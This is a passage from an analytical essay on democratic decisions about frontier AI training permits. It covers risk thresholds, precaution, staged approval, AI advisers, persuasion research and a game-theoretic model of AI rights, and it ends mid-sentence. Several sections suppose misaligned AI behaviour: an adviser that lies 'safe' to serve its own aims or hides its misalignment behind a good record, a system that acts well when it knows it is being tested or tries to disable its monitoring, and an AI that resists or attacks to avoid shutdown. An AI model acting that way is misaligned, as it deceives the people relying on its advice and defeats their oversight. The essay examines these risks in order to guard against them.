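Other dangerous industries have official limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

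The assembly's thresholds are much looser by comparison. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 2% risk over ten years gives each person about a 1-in-500 chance of dying from it per year. That is 20 times the level that British nuclear policy treats as unacceptable. A limit for AI might have to be stricter than the nuclear one, because a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of everyone dying is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, which would leave survivors and later generations.

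A threshold also implies a judgement about values. Suppose refusing the permit leaves things as they are, a safe system brings a benefit *B*, and a catastrophe brings a loss *L*. Proceeding is better on average if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

A threshold of 6% makes sense only if the catastrophe is about 16 times as bad as the benefit is good. A threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies a ratio of about 10,000. Few people who feared extinction would accept a ratio as low as 16. Legislators can debate these ratios without knowing how to train a model.

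Nobody has set such a limit for frontier AI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Governments said they intended to identify thresholds too, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that no authoritative and universally accepted set exists. Companies have meanwhile published their own safety frameworks, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone would find unacceptable.

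The companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a system can do something specific, such as assist in a serious cyberattack. Testers can check an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But the public can't tell from a capability threshold how much risk remains after the precautions. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply these thresholds differently. Some stop development or release when a system reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safety measures at each successive threshold. The companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests.

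Many companies also judge a system by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. If each of ten successive models adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and every company compares its model only with the one before, the total rises by one percentage point without any company reporting a large increase.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) objects that AI technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. It cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. But Starr also recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk that people normally accept in daily life. So experts may reasonably propose a limit. The problem with AI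 is that the company that proposes the limit also adopts it, applies it to its own product and earns money if the product passes.

Khlaaf and West also argue that talk of existential risk weakens safety standards, because technologists combine it with talk of an arms race to justify the military's rapid adoption of AI. That may describe some military lobbying, but the 2025 statement on superintelligence cites the same danger in calling for a ban. Fear of extinction can lead people to support looser or stricter limits, depending on whether they fear a rival's AI more than their own.

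*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on whether it asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept, and 0% on whether it justified departing from other industries' norms. Other developers may have done better.

In the companies' defence, somebody had to begin while governments were still discussing the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that industry frameworks may offer a route to consensus. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and relying mostly on those capabilities when making decisions. They would not treat a risk threshold as a strict rule yet, because risk estimates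 are unreliable and a strict rule would tempt companies to produce low ones. A legislature could reduce that temptation by assigning the estimates to assessors whom the company doesn't pay.

### Precaution when risk builds up

The precautionary principle is another possible decision rule. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, as quoted by the University of Texas's educational website Ethics Unwrapped, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for such principles is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered damage that timely action would have prevented. A dangerous AI training run seems an ideal case for applying the precautionary principle.

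The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubts that the principle would require a ban, or even permit one. Before applying it, someone has to choose which decisions to consider together. Suppose companies plan 20 training runs, each of which adds a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 7.7%

With a threshold of 6%, a legislature that considers the whole programme should refuse it, but one that considers each run separately should approve them all. The total risk passes 6% at the sixteenth run, but by then the company can say that the first 15 did no harm and that this one is no more dangerous than they were. In practice the threshold would also be vague, so no single run would obviously cross it. Vredenburgh takes this problem of cumulative risk from Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022).

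The problem is more obvious for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, where many AI systems gradually weaken society. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years while still borrowing from each other in an emergency, so no failure is large enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system is fragile. Central banks now use stress tests to look for this weakness, and she wants researchers to develop something similar for AI. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts they will look far enough ahead to choose a scope that leads to a ban.

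Cappelen and colleagues accept her point as a matter of politics, and add that a ban in Europe would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they think an ideal decision-maker would apply the principle correctly. Each year of development makes later development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI. A careful decision-maker would count that effect as part of that year's risk. The total risk must also cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

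Their reply shows that the precautionary principle isn't incoherent in such cases, but a legislature still needs to know when to stop. It could limit the whole programme's total risk in advance instead of judging each run separately. If the limit were 2%, five runs at 0.4% each would use up nearly all of it, and a sixth would need a new decision about the limit. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* offers some theoretical support for committing early. It models a decision-maker who won't know when they have passed a tipping point, and finds that an initial precautionary restriction is best when they are unlikely to pass that point early, because that is when people are tempted to speed up too quickly.

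The alternative may be to wait for an accident to persuade everyone. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules loose, hoping for a useful accident, would use the accident's victims as a mere means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to produce a ban but not to end humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that they only want people to make good use of accidents that happen anyway. That is more defensible, but it still depends heavily on luck.

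### Permission in stages

A compromise between approval and refusal is to give permission in stages. The company might first train a smaller version of its system on isolated computers, where independent testers would look for signs of danger. It could move to a larger version only if the testers found none and the assembly agreed. Continuing might require 67 votes and stopping only 51, with the permit lapsing if the assembly hadn't voted by a set date. The stages would have to cover training and use inside the company as well as public release, because agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked outside systems. Ziosi and colleagues observe that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

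The main advantage is that members can learn something before taking the larger risk. Suppose the tests would detect a dangerous system 70% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. The members' estimates would then change as follows.

| Members | Estimate before the tests | If the tests find nothing | If the tests find danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
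| 35 | 5% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 25 | 30% | 12.5% | 75% |

With a threshold of 2%, 60 members opposed the system before the tests. If the tests find nothing, the 35 in the middle change sides and 75 members support it. Testing is a better way to get a majority than choosing a convenient average, because it gives members a new reason to agree.

Even if the tests find danger, the 40 optimists still estimate the risk at under 2% and vote to continue. The other 60 can stop the work under a simple majority but not under a rule that requires 67 votes to stop. The assembly should therefore agree in advance on conditions that stop the work automatically, such as a system trying to disable its monitoring or testers losing access to its records. The company would then have to win a new vote to resume.

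The value of staged permission depends on how good the tests are. If they detected only 20% of dangerous systems, passing them would lower the middle group's estimate to only about 4.5%, and 60 members would still be opposed. A small version may also be harmless even if the large one is dangerous, and a capable system may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Staged permission is much less useful if the first step large enough to reveal the danger is also large enough to cause the harm.

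Deciding in stages can also lead to the mistake that Vredenburgh describes, since each stage may look like a small addition to what the assembly has already allowed. By the fourth stage, the company will have spent a lot of money, and members who approved the first three may not want to admit that they were wrong. A limit on the total risk, set before the first stage, would give them a reason to stop even if the latest stage didn't look alarming.

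Even then, some members will have good reason to feel overruled. After a clear test, the 25 most worried members still think there is a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe, and those who object to imposing the risk without consent have no reason to change their minds. Staged permission offers them more than a single approval does, because it gives them further votes and some chance of being proved right in time. They should be suspicious if the assembly changes how it pools the estimates after seeing them, or raises the total limit just as the company is about to reach it. They should be most suspicious if someone rewrites a stopping condition in the week after a system meets it.

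## When an AI system's advice conflicts with public judgement

Suppose the legislature also asks an AI system about the training permit. For ten years, this system has predicted the effects of new drugs, power stations and software more accurately than any panel of human experts. It now predicts that the training run won't cause a catastrophe. Most of the public and most of the citizens' assembly still want to refuse the permit.

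Governments often overrule human advisers, and hardly anyone thinks a government must do what its advisers say. An AI adviser is a harder case, because it could be much better than human experts and nobody may be able to follow its reasoning.

### The argument for deference

The public wants to avoid a catastrophe but doesn't want to give up new medicines needlessly. The AI is better than the public at judging whether the run would cause a catastrophe. People who want a result usually do better by following whoever is most likely to know how to get it, so the public should drop its objection and grant the permit.

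This argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of policies and the public about 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 32% of policies (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), and the AI is right in 89% of those cases. If the public always overruled the AI when they disagreed, it would gain nothing from the AI's advice.

### Facts, values and predicted votes

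Pollsters could ask opponents of the permit whether they would still refuse if they knew for certain that the AI was right. A father who would still refuse may not want his children to grow up in a world where machines do most of the work, even if nobody dies. His objection doesn't depend on whether the AI is right about catastrophes. A voter who would then accept the permit doubts the advice, and better evidence might change her mind.

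An AI's developers might try to build the public's values into its advice. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three leading ways to do this, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary from their research group, MINT. Developers can collect moral judgements from a large crowd. They can train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Or they can train it to follow written principles (constitutional AI). Schuster and Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree morally, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe a controversial answer or makes that answer politically legitimate. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* also argues that combining people's views doesn't avoid the need for deep moral commitments.

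An AI adviser trained on people's ratings might put medical progress first because most raters did. That doesn't explain why the other raters should accept the result, which is the justificatory gap that Steingrüber and Baum describe. A vote might fill this gap in a way that ratings collected by a company don't.

A better system might predict how every citizen would vote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, use elections as an analogy for choosing which questions scientists study. They argue that announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, even if the prediction were perfect, because the result gets its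 authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think people partly settle what they care about by arguing over it, and that values are not fixed facts to be discovered.

People form opinions during an election campaign partly because they will have to vote. If a country stopped holding elections to save money because it could predict the results, it might soon have fewer considered opinions to predict. The analogy with elections is weaker where the real decision involves little deliberation. If six ministers would otherwise settle the permit over lunch with the company, a good forecast of what citizens would want might be the more democratic option. Heidari and Mohseni would instead make the deliberation more inclusive. They welcome AI systems that collect preferences and propose options, and would let people delegate routine choices.

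### Checking the record

If the disagreement is only about facts, the public needs a way to tell whether the AI deserves its trust. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do. A patient doesn't have to understand pharmacology if she can see that her doctor's patients recover. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI in government, but notes that Raz limited his account to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance for themselves.

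Legislators can hold a central bank to account by checking whether inflation stays near the target, questioning the governor and appointing a new one if necessary. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still judge its results. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, these checks could all fail together, because each depends on someone being able to assess what the AI has done.

The training permit is especially hard to learn from. If the legislature follows an "unsafe" verdict, nobody finds out whether the run would have been harmless, so a system could call too many runs unsafe without its mistakes being discovered. As with the superforecasters, a good record on ordinary questions is also limited evidence of good judgement about extinction. A sufficiently capable adviser might anticipate how people will measure its success and influence the measurements.

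It also matters why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, as long as they were warned about its limits and didn't let it determine the sentence. The program's workings were hidden because its developer claimed they were a trade secret. A legislature can ban that kind of secrecy, but no law would help if people had full access to an AI's reasoning and still couldn't understand it. COMPAS also turned out to predict no better than untrained volunteers with very little information, so a court would have gained nothing by deferring to it.

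Reasoning that nobody can follow is sometimes harmless, because some answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, no matter how an AI came up with it, but nobody has a similar way to verify that a training run is safe.

Someone who favours deferring to the AI may object that these tests come from democratic theory, so an AI was bound to fail them. *Cognitive Comparability* replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and emergency powers doing worse on reversibility. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who cares only about outcomes can reject the tests, though they would still need a way to measure outcomes without relying on the AI.

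### How much a "safe" verdict is worth

An accurate AI adviser may also be misaligned. Suppose that, before anyone consults the adviser, a policy has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An aligned adviser is right 95% of the time, whether the policy is safe or unsafe. A misaligned adviser always says the policy is safe, because the policy would serve the adviser's own aims.

Imagine 1,000 such policies, with a 10% chance each time that the adviser is misaligned. Of the 200 unsafe policies, 180 go to an aligned adviser, who mistakenly calls 9 of them safe. The other 20 go to a misaligned one, who calls them all safe. Of the 800 safe policies, 684 get a correct "safe" from an aligned adviser and 80 get one from a misaligned adviser. That makes 793 "safe" verdicts, and 29 of them, or 3.7%, are for dangerous policies. If *m* is the chance that the adviser is misaligned, the general formula is

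P(unsafe, given "safe") = 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95*m*) / [0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95*m*) + 0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05*m*)]

| Chance that the adviser is misaligned | Danger after "safe" | Danger after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 83% |
| 50% | 12% | 83% |

The last column stays the same because only an aligned adviser ever gives an "unsafe" verdict. The public therefore has much better grounds for overruling a "safe" verdict than an "unsafe" one.

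People can accept the adviser's 95% accuracy and still reasonably reject its advice. If they tolerate at most a 2% chance of danger, they should approve the policy only if they put the chance of misalignment below about 3%. If they tolerate a 6% chance of danger, that limit rises to about 20%. Two citizens who agree on everything else may disagree about the policy because one trusts the AI's makers a little less.

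These figures rest on several assumptions, including that the 20% comes from a source other than the adviser and that a misaligned adviser always says "safe". But an existing AI that would lose its place to the new one might have reason to call it unsafe. If 10% of advisers were misaligned and always said "unsafe", an "unsafe" verdict would mean only a 62% chance of danger, while "safe" would be as reliable as in the first row. To interpret a verdict, the public would therefore have to know which way a misaligned adviser would lie.

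The calculation also assumes that the adviser's alignment is unrelated to the danger of the policy. That is doubtful if the same company built the adviser and the new system, because a flaw in its training methods could affect both. Suppose advisers are misaligned in 30% of the cases where the new system is dangerous and 5% of the cases where it is safe, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. The probability of danger after a "safe" verdict then rises from 3.7% to about 8%.

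A long record of good advice doesn't necessarily show that an AI adviser is aligned. An adviser that had called everything safe for ten years would have made obvious mistakes by now. A more worrying kind of misaligned adviser gives honest advice about drugs and power stations and lies only when a decision matters to its own aims. Its record would look exactly like an aligned adviser's, so ten good years are no evidence against this kind of misalignment.

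### Authority among equals

Even if the adviser were certainly aligned, someone would have to explain why its advice should bind anyone. Revel and Pénigaud regard deference to a superior AI as a new form of epistocracy. They argue that people in a democracy authorise their rulers conditionally and as relative equals. If everyone regarded an AI's judgement as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist it, so the authorisation would become unconditional.

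They also think voting has an advantage that a more sophisticated system would lose. Everyone knows how votes are counted, and knows that everyone else knows. If an AI combined millions of written opinions into a decision, citizens couldn't verify that it had treated them equally. Nor could they hold the AI responsible. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any choice, but it has no job to lose, whereas a minister who approves a disastrous training run can lose her job and her reputation.

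A law could partly answer the point about responsibility by making the company liable for the advice. A harder objection is that citizens could vote to give the AI authority for four years and then decide whether to renew it, which would be a real authorisation. *Cognitive Comparability* suggests how this could go wrong even if every step were democratic. A legislature that saw the AI perform well in one field would sensibly hand over another, and might hand over a third in a crisis. After 20 years, the country might have nobody left who could do the work, and so be unable to act on a vote against renewal.

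Heidari and Mohseni fear the same loss in science, and want researchers to keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. A government could likewise keep a staff of human risk assessors, even if the AI is better at assessing risk and the staff would look like a waste of money in most years.

### When refusing advice costs lives

Suppose the new system would find treatments that save 50,000 people in its first year. If the AI is right and the public refuses the permit, those people die so that the public can make its own decision, which is hard to justify to their families.

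Heidari and Mohseni answer a version of this objection, in which AI-driven research could cure a disease years sooner. They first reply that people can use a treatment before they understand it. General anaesthesia worked for more than a century without a full explanation, and lithium still does. They also argue that relying on what nobody understands makes people less able to anticipate and correct the consequences. In the extreme, they say, humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. They concede that extreme urgency may justify putting speed before understanding, and they admit that their replies don't remove the harm of delaying a cure.

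Their first reply is the most persuasive, but it works because doctors can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers before giving it to everyone, and can stop if something goes wrong. That reasoning supports following the AI's advice about many ordinary policies, but it doesn't apply to a training run whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

In the adviser example, as a rough guide, refusing saves more lives on average if the possible disaster would kill enough people to outweigh the 50,000.

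| Chance of danger after "safe" | Refusing saves more lives if the disaster would kill more than |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 3.8 million |
| 3.7% | 1.3 million |
| 12% | 370,000 |

If a policy would kill a few thousand people at worst, that toll is far below all three figures, and a public that kept rejecting such policies would be letting people die for little reason. A disaster that killed billions would be far above all three. Refusing would save more lives on average if the disaster would kill more than about 200 million people, even if the adviser were certainly aligned and right 99.9% of the time. All this assumes that refusing removes the danger. If another country trains the same system a month later, the patients may die without anyone else being safer.

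### Letting an AI draft the compromise

An AI can also influence a decision while people are still making up their minds. In 2024, a team led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group might agree on. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a leading philosopher of deliberative democracy.

In the system Revel and Pénigaud describe, each member of a group, usually about five people, privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements. For each member, a second model, trained on how that person ranked statements about another subject, predicts how they would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. The members then rank the best four drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a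 winner. The members propose changes to the winning statement, and the process runs once more.

The team tested the system with more than 5,700 people on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate change. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people, and the groups ended up less divided. These results are impressive given that participants never talk to each other. But less division may not be an improvement, depending on the group's purpose.

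In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers makes the agonistic objection that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as success, which settled the purpose of democracy before anyone took part. The machine has to end with a single statement that the group endorses, whereas Habermas himself accepted that deliberation might end without agreement. The researchers also used a language model to generate the questions and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants didn't control the agenda. Wichers cites the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who worries that people may see the AI's statements as more neutral than they are and stop examining them. Revel and Pénigaud, who like parts of the design, object in a footnote that a "mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation."

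A statement about existential risk that most people could accept can hide how worried some of them are. An assembly in which 25 of 100 members expect a 30% chance of catastrophe might endorse "AI development should proceed carefully, with strong safeguards." The legislature would not learn from that statement that a quarter of the assembly was so alarmed.

Wichers goes too far in calling the problem "categorical" and thinking better programming can't fix it. A human chair who drafts a joint statement also decides what to leave out, and Revel and Pénigaud note that developers could instruct the Habermas Machine to describe disagreements instead. They also discuss Generative Social Choice, a method that produces several statements. If 100 people get four statements, any group of at least 25 with a common view, including the worried members, should get one that represents it. But this method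 also relies on a model's predictions of what people would support, so members should see the statements and vote on them.

Wichers is more positive about Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot explained its proposals to voters. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions, and the party won 11 seats in the 2026 lower house election. Party leaders still had to choose which concerns to represent, and voters could punish them for choosing badly. But the chatbot's code contained a list of blocked terms that limited what it would say on some issues, and it isn't clear whether the party knew about the specific restrictions. A legislature should ask for any list of blocked terms before it lets an AI explain the training permit.

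### Advice that persuades

Suppose the legislature publishes the AI's advice and invites citizens to discuss it with the system. After a month, a majority supports the permit. People may support it because the AI informed them, or just because it is very good at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had chatted about something non-political.

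| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (a later experiment) | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters managed 9.7 points but still lost. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell whether their partner was making things up.

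In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. Chatbots can also influence political views. Nature Asia describes experiments around several national elections, including one with 2,306 Americans, in which chatbots argued for a candidate and had the most influence on people who had opposed that candidate.

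When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the human persuaders. The participants had also volunteered for a conversation, whereas many citizens would ignore a government chatbot. But a vote usually takes place on a particular day, so a large effect could decide it even if the effect lasted only a few weeks. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If 60% of the public opposed the permit and half of those opponents had such a conversation, support could rise from 40% to about 54%, even if the AI's claims were false.

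The researchers had told these systems to persuade, and an adviser told to inform might have less effect. But the instructions matter less than one might hope, because the persuasive systems worked mostly by giving people information. A legislature could hold the adviser and its opponents to the same word limits and leave some time between the adviser's testimony and the vote.

### Voting advice

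Advice can be biased even if nobody intends it. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) made up 36,300 voter profiles and asked five models from three companies which party each voter should support in Japan's 2026 election. Changing a profile's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographics moved them by at most 7. The models were therefore responding mainly to policy views, as they should. But all five recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested.

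The likely cause is the mix of sources available to the models. Wichers explains that most major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while the Communist Party's website and newspaper are freely available. The models sometimes treated the newspaper as independent journalism. Stanford APARC, a research centre at Hall's university, quotes him and Miyazaki as suggesting that the information a model can retrieve may matter as much as its training. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall adds that the models are not confident enough to correct for the skewed information they retrieve.

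Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice, after popular ones recommended two of 15 parties far too often. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from Germany. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views on taxes, immigration and climate change of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election. For a slim majority, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen, and people with little education or interest in politics gained the most. Only a little over 10% would have been worse matched if they had followed its advice.

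But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and almost never recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't trace the reason. Three issues also give little basis for judging anyone's vote. Still, the study shows how an adviser can help most people while failing a particular minority nearly every time. Advice about risk could have the same problem even if it were 95% accurate on average, if most of the errors concerned one region or one kind of disaster.

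### A procedure for disagreeing with the adviser

The legislature should begin by consulting several AI systems instead of one. How much this helps depends on whether the systems are independent. The table below keeps the earlier assumptions, including a 10% chance of misalignment, and shows the remaining danger if every system's answer is "safe".

| Number of systems that all say "safe" | If each may be misaligned independently | If they are all aligned or all misaligned |
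|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 2.8% |
| 10 | practically zero | 3.8% |

In the last column, ten systems are slightly worse than one. Ten aligned advisers with independent errors would all call a safe policy safe only about 60% of the time, so perfect agreement starts to look suspicious. The systems should come from different companies, with different training data and sources, and none should come from the company that wants the permit. The Japanese experiment shows that using different companies isn't enough if their models all draw on the same newspaper. The legislature could check whether the systems make the same mistakes by testing them on old cases with known answers.

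Each system should then publish its reasons. A language model can give fluent reasons for almost anything, so they are worth little unless they contain claims that someone else can check, such as a test result or a prediction about what a smaller version of the new system will do. If a system can't make any checkable claims, the legislature should treat its verdict as an unsupported number and rely on it less.

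Whichever way the AI's advice goes, one of the two expert teams from the hearing on risk estimates can argue against it. That team needs enough time to look for false claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the audience won't notice them. The team would be worth paying even though it would sometimes defend a position that turns out to be wrong, partly because its work preserves skills the country would need if it stopped using the AI.

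The law should say that the legislature may reject the advice without first proving it wrong. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that people who overrule an AI should do so openly, which here would mean a recorded vote and a written explanation. The explanation should separate objections to the AI's factual claims from objections to its values, and estimate how many deaths the refusal might cause. Overruling an "unsafe" verdict could require a larger majority than overruling a "safe" one, unless there is reason to think that a misaligned adviser would exaggerate the danger.

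Both sides should also state probabilities, so that an independent body can score them later. One simple score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the harm happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose the AI gives the harm a 4% chance and the assembly gives it 20%. If the harm doesn't happen, the AI scores 0.0016 and the assembly 0.04. If it does, they score about 0.92 and 0.64. One year without harm would be little evidence that the AI forecasts better. After a refusal there is no outcome to score, so both sides should also predict events that will happen anyway, such as how a similar system abroad behaves in tests.

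After a few years, these records would show whether the right to reject the advice still had any practical effect. If a legislature had accepted all of the last 200 recommendations, the advice might have been excellent, or legislators might have stopped reading it. One way to find out would be to include a recommendation with a deliberate error and see whether anyone objected before the vote.

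## When AI systems pursue aims of their own

Suppose the legislature grants the training permit, and the finished system pursues an aim nobody intended. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It may know that people want medicines, but using its computers to develop them would take time away from finding primes. Better evidence won't settle this conflict, because neither side is wrong about the facts.

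People with incompatible aims share a country through rights, bargains, elected representatives and a separation of powers. These arrangements work best when neither side can simply take what it wants, when someone can enforce promises, when each side knows who it is dealing with, and when both have something to lose. An AI system could fail all four conditions. It might become far stronger than people and escape the reach of the courts. It can copy itself, which could make it unclear who people are dealing with, and it owns nothing under current law, so it may have little to lose.

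### Why both sides might attack

The company that owns an AI system may retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, point out that the company often has good reason to do so, since a system that shares 40% of its owner's aims is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI has an equally good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its aims after a shutdown. If it fought back, the authorities would probably side with the company, so the AI might treat everyone as an enemy. The public would then share the danger created by a shutdown that benefits the company.

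One model is a game between two players, "humans" and "AI". Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Only the relative size of the payoffs matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

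If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI is peaceful, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for the AI, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which many people also see in the AI race. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

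Salib and Goldstein assume in their payoffs that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is easier than defending. They accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Treating "humans" as one player is a more doubtful simplification. A company, a parliament and a foreign government want different things, and a clever AI could make a separate deal with each.

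### Why a right to exist may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it. People could still make it work mostly for them, but they would have to spare it the worst treatment. In the model, this moves 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 payoff to an AI that obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI, because it would gain by attacking them if they left it alone.

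This peace is also fragile. Humans must give the AI more than 1,000 or it will attack, and they must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it. Humans can do both only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no promise of this kind works.

The AI might not believe the promise of protection anyway, because humans would lose as much by keeping it as the AI would gain. If the AI is also growing stronger, people have a reason to break their word and attack while they still can. Thucydides thought Sparta's similar fear of a rising Athens made the Peloponnesian War inevitable.

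### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies already can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. Trade creates new value, whereas the promise not to delete the AI only moved value from one side to the other.

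They ignore discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But more trades can't always make up for discounting. Suppose each side thinks that after every trade there is a 0.1% chance that the relationship ends and leaves it with nothing. Even an endless series of trades is then worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, on average, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. This is a problem for democracies, where laws are meant to stay open to change. If every election might end the AI's right to own property, the right may do little to keep the peace.

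A known end date for trade would be worse. Shortly before the last trade, the remaining trades are worth less than an attack, so both sides plan to attack. Each side then has a reason to strike a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier point, back to the first trade. The model therefore works only if trade has no known end date.

Even then, contracts only turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so each side still has to trust the other. If *V* is the total value of trade to each side and *q* is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, peace is the better choice when

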